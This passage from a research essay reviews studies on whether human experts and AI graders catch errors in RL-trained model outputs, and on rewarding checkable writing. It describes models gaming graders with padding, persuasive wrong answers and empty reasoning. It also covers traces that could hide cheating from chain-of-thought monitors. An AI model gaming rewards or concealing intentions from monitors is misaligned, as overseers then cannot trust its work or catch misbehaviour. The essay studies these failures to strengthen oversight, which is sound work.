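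In the closest study with human specialists, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the untrained model as the grader. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted for each judgment. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

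The experts were less impressed with how easy the plans were to carry out. They chose the trained model's plan as the clearer one in 43.7% of comparisons and the more feasible one in 36.4%. They disagreed here with the training grader, which had scored the plans as increasingly efficient. The experts noticed the extra complexity, so they were not misled about every aspect of the plans.

A jury of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts on individual plans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody carried out the plans, so this figure doesn't show whether the jury or the experts judged them better. The experts also applied the rubric leniently, often crediting an item if the plan addressed it at all.

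The experts never saw the plans that were most likely to mislead them. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising while those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell behind, so Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100 for the human study. They report that later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have been fooling the grader. Showing the experts those plans too would have tested whether the detail also fooled people. They also point out that a company training a frontier model would have no stronger model to help it choose a checkpoint, so it would need human experts.

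Medical studies give mixed results. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four physicians corrected the rubrics for a set of hospital cases and then used them to grade a trained model's answers. Their scores correlated only moderately with the automatic grader's (0.43 to 0.57). In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of cases and judged its plans for managing patients to be at least as safe in 96.9%. The automatic grader also scored the trained model higher. This is good evidence that training against a rubric can produce answers that specialists want, but the clinicians' preferences don't show how many errors they missed in both models' answers.

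No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the same specialists' error rates at several checkpoints of one training run. Goel and colleagues used specialists, but had no known correct answers and tested only one trained checkpoint. Wen and colleagues compared the same evaluators before and after the model was trained and knew which programs were correct, but the evaluators were students. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human experts graded proofs from 170 internal models during the development of a system for olympiad mathematics. Those grades could help show whether experts' error rates change during training, but the published analysis uses them to test an automatic grader (correlation 0.87), not the experts.

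### How well specialists catch errors

The danger depends on how many errors specialists miss in the first place. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

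0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives *p* ≈ 5%, which is impressively low for such hard material, but the estimate assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that 10% of the proofs contain an error so well hidden that every judge misses it. The judges always agree about those proofs, so all the disagreement comes from the other 90%. If the error rate on the rest were about 5.7%, the judges would still agree 90.4% of the time, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases from agreement alone, even though each judge would now misjudge about 15% of all proofs.

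Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the instructions were unclear. This gives some reason to worry about hidden errors, because if one expert often misses a mistake, two will sometimes miss the same one.

Experts also agree more about whether an answer is right than about what is wrong with it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. This is a problem for re-grading because the answers that need a specialist usually have no known result to compare against.

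The form of the text may also affect agreement. In *GTBench* (2026), the same two experts graded two sets of AI-written proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Their kappa was 0.77 for proofs written in response to a simple request, but 0.48 when the prompt told the models to reason step by step. Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean more false positives, and the two sets of proofs may have differed in difficulty. But the result shows that an expert panel's reliability on one kind of output may not carry over to another, as step 4 assumes it does.

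How accurately experts judge can also depend on the grading method. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. They then asked 51 practising lawyers to judge the answers, either by scoring each one against an expert-written rubric or by choosing the better of two. The answer meant to be better got the higher rubric score in 54.2% of comparisons, barely above chance. When lawyers chose directly, they picked it in 66.9% of comparisons and took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

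Much of that advantage was tied to length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues made the worse answer the longer one in 300 comparisons and had lawyers repeat them. They estimate that about 66% of the preference beyond chance was associated with length. If the same share applied to the whole set, direct choices would fall to around 56%, close to the rubric's score. A longer answer can be better in legal work because it covers more exceptions. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, training made answers about three to four times as long, so a panel that only picks its favourite could mistake padding for improvement.

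### Known answers and planted errors

The most direct safeguard is to test the specialists as well as the grader. Developers can mix in outputs they already know to be right or wrong and calculate the specialists' false positive rate for each checkpoint. This would expose the failure in the worked example, which does not show up in either approval or agreement.

The test doesn't need to be very large. By a standard calculation, about 110 wrong outputs from each checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, if the judgments are independent. At 50 minutes each, these roughly 220 judgments would take specialists about 180 hours.

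A few known answers can also prevent training from going wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an AI evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. After long training, the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The collapse did not occur when the evaluator was given the true answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%. This is only indirect support for using known answers to check people, because the problems had definite answers and the evaluator was an AI.

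Developers use rubrics mostly where known answers are scarce, but they can create known answers by planting errors in good outputs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written code and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To discourage easy bugs, they asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

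Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run the programs and spent about 50 minutes on each task, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that training produces. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the natural bugs reviewers had caught earlier, but that comparison leaves out natural bugs that nobody caught. A specialist might find every inequality reversed on purpose and still accept an argument whose flaw runs through the whole text. Planting new errors in outputs from the latest checkpoint would help, since they would at least appear in text written in the current style. A sneaky prover, trained to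 write convincing wrong solutions, could supply errors that are harder to find.

### Blinding, panels, time and confidence

Specialists who know they are reading the latest checkpoint may expect it to be better. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. They read its answers to difficult questions and researched them online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The participants weren't specialists, and the study did not test blinding, but it suggests that an expectation can persist despite an honest attempt to check.

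It is easy to hide from evaluators which checkpoint wrote an answer, and Wen and colleagues did so. They also made sure that no evaluator saw the same question twice, since a problem may be easier the second time. The order of the answers should also be random. Kirchner and colleagues showed contractors outputs from successive rounds of training in order, so they could not separate the effect of the text from fatigue. Even with blinding, if later answers are three times as long, a specialist will soon guess which answers came from the later checkpoint.

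A panel with plenty of time is the most expensive safeguard, and *QEDBENCH* (2026) is a good model of one. It recruited 48 experts in mathematics and theoretical computer science and gave each only problems in their own field. Where possible, two experts graded each proof independently, marked where the errors were, and passed disagreements to a third. The work took more than 1,000 hours.

Extra readers help most when each one is already fairly reliable. If three specialists each accept 29.6% of wrong outputs, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote accepts only 21.1%. But if each accepts 47.9%, the majority still accepts 46.9%, so the panel needs three times as many reviews for almost no improvement. Requiring all three to approve would cut that to 11%, but it would also reject about half of the correct outputs if each specialist accepts 80% of them. If the specialists' mistakes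 overlap, more than 11% of wrong outputs would get through even with this stricter rule.

More time would also help to separate slow text from misleading text, but nobody seems to have compared timed and untimed specialists across checkpoints.

Recording time and confidence helps explain a change but can't replace known answers. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the time records helped rule out carelessness, and developers could have sent the verdicts that programmers gave with 75% confidence for a second look. But reviewing only those verdicts would have missed the wrong answers that people accepted with complete confidence in the reading-comprehension experiment.

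Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check a few outputs themselves can also be misled into thinking that the model has improved, because they are human evaluators too.

### Running the code and tracing the sources

Evidence from outside the text is harder for a policy to influence. A reviewer can run a program, look up a quotation or repeat a calculation, and the result doesn't depend on how well the output reads. But the reviewer still has to choose what to check. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but they approved wrong programs because their tests were too easy.

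Looking up cited sources also protects correct work from being marked wrong. In *IMProofBench*, some experts who re-graded a sound proof marked it wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. A specialist who looks up the citation avoids that mistake, and also catches a theorem that the model has invented.

Developers can require similar discipline from the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models trained on rubrics gained credit just by stating that their answers were correct or met the criteria. A revised grader had to quote the lines of the response that satisfied each criterion about content, and a further check confirmed that the response contained those lines. When the researchers regraded the flagged answers, the scores fell. Requiring quotes removes credit for empty claims, but the grader can quote a false drug dose as easily as a true one, so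 someone still has to check the dose against a medical source.

### What AI critics add, including false alarms

Specialists could also get help from a model that looks for faults. McAleese and colleagues trained such a critic, CriticGPT, and had contractors review code with its comments already filled in. The contractors, who could delete, edit or add comments, wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which collects worked solutions with annotated errors for testing methods like this, cites an earlier result in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

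McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who read its comment found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating this much only 6% of the time. The gap is partly due to selection, because the 24% refers only to answers the critic had flagged, but the flags are still useful for directing scarce expert time.

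About three-quarters of the flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Critic models reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with a critic fell in between because they deleted some, but not all, of the bad comments. Critiques that made more points were more likely to include both the real bug and a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

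Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic halves the specialists' false positive rate on the late checkpoint's outputs to about 24%, but that its false alarms lead them to accept only 70% of correct outputs instead of 80%. Of the 1,000 outputs, they now accept 280 correct ones and 144 wrong ones, so 66% of the approved outputs are correct, up from 52.7%. This is clearly better for anyone using the outputs, but they also reject 120 correct outputs instead of 80. If the verdicts feed back into the reward, training will discourage whatever the critic wrongly objects to.

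False alarms may fall mainly on unusual work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI checker compared AI-written proofs with human ones and reported 29 errors, of which two experts confirmed 26. In the other three, the checker objected to a missing case about cubes because a longer human proof included it, but the statement being proved did not require that case. Three false alarms in 29 is a good record, but a reviewer who trusted the checker would have rejected correct proofs because they differed from the human version.

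The form of the help affects how much people defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

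Jain and colleagues then gave the people help from the same AI. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when they saw only its search results and selected quotations. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly gave their proof judges a list of possible problems but no verdict. The judges reported working faster and catching more errors. Their rate of agreement with the model that wrote the lists did not change significantly, which suggests they had not simply begun to follow it.

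Another option is to show the expert the case for each answer. Recchia and colleagues had some of their 192 participants read a model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. They also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study of people working with AI and concluded that much of the benefit probably came from people who knew things the model did not. A specialist has more of that knowledge than most people, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

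Help that works at one checkpoint may not work at later ones. As Jain and colleagues' participants gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and the more directive help began to reduce it.

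## Whether checkability should be part of the grade

Known answers, AI critics and extra time all help evaluators assess what a model writes. Developers could also train the model to write outputs that are easier to check, by making checkability part of the reward. But any score for checkability is another proxy, and a model can learn to raise it without making its outputs easier to check.

### Four possible rewards

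The simplest way to include checkability in the grade is to add a readability item to the rubric. A rubric for medical answers might give 8 points for content and 2 for clear writing. The item measures the grader's impression of the text, so it is easy to score and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But a model can earn those 2 points with short sentences and tidy headings even if the advice is wrong. It can also earn them by leaving out an awkward step, which makes the answer smoother to read but harder to check.

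Readability is a poor guide to correctness. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) tested how well models could reconstruct deliberately scrambled programs. Among the models with extra training for this task, Ministral often had the highest readability scores, but GPT-4.1-mini was much better at preserving what the original program did.

A reward can instead depend on whether a weaker model, the verifier, accepts the work. This measures how checkable the work is for that particular verifier. Kirchner and colleagues used such a reward in their prover-verifier training, and it helped people check solutions as well as the verifier. But if the reward depends only on acceptance, a wrong solution that fools the verifier gets as much reward as a right one. When they tried that version, they found no good evidence that it helped people.

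A stricter rule would give no reward for work that an evaluator can't verify within a set budget, such as ten minutes. The evaluator answers "correct", "incorrect" or "can't tell", and only "correct" earns a reward. This would stop rewarding unintelligible right answers like those produced late in OpenAI's mathematics experiment. It would do much less about persuasive errors, because a misled evaluator answers "correct". A policy could also exploit the rule by claiming less, such as by reporting one obvious bug instead of assessing the whole program. Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second limit resembles such a budget, but they used it to measure legibility, not to calculate the reward.

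The most direct design rewards the model when evaluators judge its work correctly, whether they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. With the hurried judge's invented approval rates for the problem about Shawna's father, the average rewards would be:

| Solution | Judge's approval | Judge's accuracy | Correctness + judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (45) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
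| Obvious slip (36) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Buried slip (75) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Rewarding a model for people's approval makes a hidden mistake score higher than an obvious one. Rewarding it when people correctly judge whether its answer is right reverses this. But under that reward alone, an obvious mistake scores almost as well as a right answer, so a model could do well by writing things that are plainly wrong. Rewarding the model for correct answers as well fixes this.

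This design needs known answers, as well as verdicts on far more outputs than people have time to read. A model that predicts people's verdicts could replace them, but the policy could then exploit that model's mistakes. Evaluators could also score well without checking anything if the policy's wrong answers had a recognizable style, such as more hesitant wording. They would then fail to catch a wrong answer written confidently.

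### How much weight to give readability

Suppose a developer adds a readability score *r*, between 0 and 1, to a correctness score *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = *c* + *w* × *r*

If readability has weight *w* in the grade, a correct answer with readability 0.2 earns 1 + 0.2*w*, and a wrong answer with readability 0.9 earns 0.9*w*. The wrong answer scores higher when 0.7*w* is greater than 1, which means *w* is above about 1.43.

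| Weight | Correct but hard to read | Wrong but easy to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

With a weight below 1, no wrong answer can beat a right one, because readability can't exceed 1. But a small weight doesn't help when every attempt at a problem is wrong. GRPO, the algorithm that Robeyns and Aitchison used to improve code quality, compares each output with the others for the same prompt:

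advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes two wrong answers with readability 0.3 and 0.9. If readability has a weight of 0.1 in the reward, the answers score 0.03 and 0.09, and their advantages are −1 and +1. With a weight of 2, they score 0.6 and 1.8, but the advantages are still −1 and +1 because the weight cancels out. On problems the model can't solve, a tiny readability term therefore pushes it towards well-written wrong answers as strongly as a large one would.

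Some real experiments have used weights above the threshold in the example. Robeyns and Aitchison gave quality a weight of 0.5, which is 1.67 times the 0.3 they gave to the share of tests passed. The remaining 0.2 was for correct formatting. Leaving formatting aside, a program that fails every test but scores 0.9 for quality earns 0.45, more than the 0.40 earned by one that passes every test but scores 0.2 for quality.

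Even so, correctness did not generally collapse. The share of tests passed on new problems was:

| Model | Without the quality reward | With the quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Quality scores rose for all three models. The threshold shows when trading correctness for quality would increase the reward, but a model that can write clean, working code doesn't have to make that trade. For OLMo, the smallest and weakest of the three, clean code may have been easier to produce than working code. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that the quality reward did not reduce correctness. OLMo's drop in correctness contradicts this, but with only 200 problems, the drop could be noise.

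The failure is much more obvious when quality is the whole reward. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, in which an automatic analyser finds no defects. They then averaged the quality score, which is 1 if the analyser finds no defects and 0 otherwise, with the share of tests passed. Under that average, a defect-free program that runs but passes no tests still scores 0.5, the same as a fully working program with one defect. On security tasks, their two larger models still wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the alternatives they tested.

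### Rewarding readability only in correct answers

A developer can avoid the trade by giving the readability bonus only to correct answers:

reward = *c* × (1 + *w* × *r*)

The correct answer in the example still earns 1 + 0.2*w*, but the wrong one earns 0 at any weight. This is called gating. It also solves the problem with GRPO, because when every attempt is wrong, they all earn 0 and readability has no effect. When every attempt is right, the bonus still favours the clearer ones, whereas correctness alone would give them all the same reward.

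The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this approach for secondary goals such as the quality of a model's reasoning. *StructReward* (2026) applies it to multimodal problems, which can combine text and images. A correct answer earns a reward of 0.25, plus up to about 0.86 for reasoning steps that match a reference solution. A wrong answer earns neither, even if many of its steps match.

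Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a gated reward for programming. They had a model write reasoning for each problem, then produce improved versions and versions with subtle flaws such as a factual error or a logical gap. They trained a reward model to distinguish the better versions from the worse ones. When they then trained a model to write programs, the reward model's score counted only if the program passed every test. Average accuracy over several benchmarks was 50.4% before this training, 54.9% after training with only test and format rewards, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning reward.

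This shows that grading the reasoning can improve accuracy as well as compete with it. But it is weak evidence about legibility, because nobody tested whether people could check the reasoning. The reward model was also rather unreliable. It picked the better reasoning in 62.6% of 219 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Gating probably limited the harm from its mistakes, since they could not raise the reward for a program that failed its tests.

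### When the judge of correctness is misled

Gating is only as reliable as the check that decides which answers are correct. Suppose the hurried judge makes that decision, accepting the correct but hard-to-read answer 95% of the time and the wrong but readable one 60% of the time. Their average rewards are now:

- correct answer: 0.95 × (1 + 0.2*w*)
- wrong answer: 0.60 × (1 + 0.9*w*)

Without a readability bonus, the correct answer scores 0.95 and the wrong answer 0.60. With a bonus weight of 1, both score 1.14, and with any larger weight the wrong answer scores higher.

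Gating still helps a little, because with the same judge, an ungated reward would favour the wrong answer at any weight above 0.5. But these figures assume that good writing doesn't affect the judge. If good writing raised the wrong answer's acceptance rate to 70%, the gated reward would favour that answer at any weight above about 0.57.

A gated readability bonus can also reward wrong answers when the check is automatic. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program earned the reward by passing two easy tests, so such a bonus would have gone to tidy programs that passed those tests even if they failed harder ones. Gating works best on problems where the answer can be checked reliably, which are also the problems where it is least needed.

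Even with known answers, gating can have side effects: Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-gated reward trained less well than the one that put convincingness first.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of the simplest readability rewards in a leading model. Its R1-Zero model had learned to reason from two rewards, one for correct answers and one for marking where its reasoning began and ended. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

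For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word trace that should be in English but contains 20 Chinese words gets a language score of 0.9. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward, even when the answer was wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer entirely in English can't score higher than a correct one in mixed languages, because the language score never exceeds 1.

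A model could raise this score without becoming clearer. Adding 200 words of English padding to the same trace would lift its score to 0.95, and nonsense made up of English words would score 1. The reward also can't detect a missing step or an ordinary word used with a new meaning.

To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward, but without it the model mixed languages more as training went on. With the reward, performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek shows these results in a chart but doesn't state the size of the drop, which it accepted because people prefer readable text.

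This is good evidence that a reward aimed at one kind of drift can prevent it with little loss of performance. The test did not use the full-sized R1 or measure whether readers could find errors. Keeping to one language evidently doesn't make a trace legible in every way, because Jose's AI judge later rated R1's traces almost as illegible as R1-Zero's.

### Rewards for complete, structured or short reasoning

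*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests a more demanding reward, which measures whether a trace contains enough information to determine the answer. The researchers remove any statement of the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. The idea is that if the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should not change the answer.

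They added this score to the correctness reward with a weight of 1 and trained a small Qwen model. Its traces became more complete, and it was about as accurate as a model trained only for correct answers. The obvious way to exploit the score is to copy the question into the trace, so the researchers rescored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained.

The score has other weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini only has to give the same answer twice, so a trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer gets full marks. With a weight of 1, such a trace earns as much as a right answer with vague reasoning. A trace can also skip steps that GPT-4o-mini can fill in but that a less capable reader would need.

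Other experiments reward the structure of the reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) scores traces using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument. Adding this score to the reward improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics and science questions more than a comparison reward did. Both rewards encouraged traces of similar length, so the improvement did not come merely from writing more. But the length reward encouraged traces of more than 30 sentences, which is a lot of extra text to check for a grade-school problem that can be solved in four to seven steps.

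A model can also meet a structural requirement without doing any of the reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for correct formatting. Models first trained to imitate worked examples did not do this, although one wrote less and less reasoning as training continued.

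Rewards for brevity can have the same result. An early version of the method in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave higher rewards to outputs that were shorter than others for the same problem. The model soon left the reasoning section empty and guessed the answer. Even when the reasoning isn't empty, making it shorter may not help readers. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, concise traces tended to be less useful to weaker models trying to finish the problem.

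Most of these experiments report accuracy or the score used in training, and neither shows whether the work became easier to check. Kadam found a similar gap in research on code, where only 70 of 628 studies measured any kind of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also compared several methods with the simple alternative of generating several programs and keeping the one that an analyser and other measures ranked highest. Training for quality and repeatedly showing the model an analyser's warnings each clearly beat this alternative only on the number of problems that the methods' own analysers detected. An AI judge also gave lower ratings to the code from the method that used warnings, on every model.

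### Should developers grade checkability?

The main reason to include checkability in the grade is that evaluators may otherwise be unable to keep up with the models they evaluate. DeepSeek's comparison shows that a feature that makes outputs readable can deteriorate when training doesn't reward it, and OpenAI's mathematics experiment shows that whole solutions can become less readable in the same way. The harm can also build up. If evaluators' verdicts are used to reward the next model, their mistakes become part of its training, and its work may mislead them further.

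However, a developer who trains a model to score well on readability can't use the same score as independent evidence that people still understand its work. Some measure has to stay outside training, like the blind human comparisons that Robeyns and Aitchison used.

Another objection is that some correct work is hard to explain. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but find hard to justify in words. A model that gets no reward for unexplained answers might learn to avoid such tasks, or to invent plausible reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. Checkability also depends on the verifier. No person could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof within a reasonable budget, but Lean can check them all.

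Grading for checkability may also reduce accuracy. The losses range from slight in DeepSeek's coding tests to around 20 percentage points in the original prover-verifier experiment, though that figure may be an overestimate. A small loss may be worthwhile for medical advice that a doctor will review, but it makes less sense for a calculation that a program can check completely.

Developers could leave training unchanged and select clear outputs afterwards. Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving code, and only one clearly beat this kind of selection on the technique's own main target, which is about as many as chance would produce. Selection takes more computing time for each answer and, like training, can favor outputs that exploit a flawed score. On two of the models, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of candidates grew.

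When answers can be checked reliably, a readability reward given only to correct answers seems worth trying, since it can't make a wrong answer beat a right one. A general bonus for clear writing is much riskier if people or a rubric grader judge correctness. Rewarding evaluators' accuracy on problems with known answers would be safer, as would using a verifier trained on solutions written to fool it.

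### Grading answers but not reasoning traces

The arguments are different for a reasoning trace, because developers also use it to look for misbehaviour. If a model writes in its trace that it will cheat on a test, a monitor can catch the cheating. But if training penalizes that sentence, the model may stop writing it and still cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025 that developers may need to avoid strong optimization pressure on traces, even if this has drawbacks, because it is hard to tell when a model has started writing traces that hide something.

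On this view, developers should grade the final answer, not the reasoning trace. They can still ask for a clear explanation in the answer, or have a separate model translate the trace into one. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this kind of translator partly because they worried that training pressure on the trace could limit accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions.

In training R1, DeepSeek applied different rewards to different parts of the response. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, and the language reward applied directly to the trace. Grading only the answer may still affect the trace, since habits can carry over from one to the other.

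Researchers who favour making traces readable reply that an ungraded trace is of little use to a monitor that can't understand it. They also distinguish between grading how a trace is written and grading its content. DeepSeek's language reward measures the share of words in the target language, so a plan to cheat scores the same as an honest plan if both are in English. An AI judge asked to rate "clarity" might also penalise reasoning that sounds improper, which could teach the model to leave it out.

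Some would filter traces instead of rewarding them. Developers often train a new model to imitate an older model's traces, and they could discard the illegible ones first. The new model then starts from readable examples, and its later reinforcement learning doesn't need to score its traces. But if the filter also removes suspicious reasoning, the new model will learn from a misleadingly clean set of examples. Filtering is also difficult if nearly every trace contains some strange wording, and later training could bring the drift back. Imitation carries its own risk, since safety training that imitated example traces seems to have made o3's repetition worse.

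A more ambitious proposal is to train a model's reasoning trace and its answer to express the same character, in the hope that good motives will guide both. But a trace can sound well-intentioned without describing how the model produced the answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* partly addresses that problem by rewarding the model when its trace affects the answer at all. The researchers cut the trace off at ten points and measured how probable the model's final answer was at each point. If the answer is already just as probable near the start, the rest of the trace has little effect on it, and the score is close to zero. Training with this reward also tended to make traces more complete, without reducing accuracy. But a trace can affect the answer and still leave out a motive, or affect it through words that mean something different to the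 model than to a reader.

None of these experiments measured whether a readability reward makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Researchers could test this by extending DeepSeek's comparison. They would train two copies of a model, one with the language reward and one without, on tasks where cheating is possible, and record how often each copy cheats and how often a monitor catches it from the trace. If the monitor caught at least as large a share of the cheating by the copy trained with the reward, that would support grading the form of a trace. If it caught a smaller share, developers would have reason not to grade even the language.
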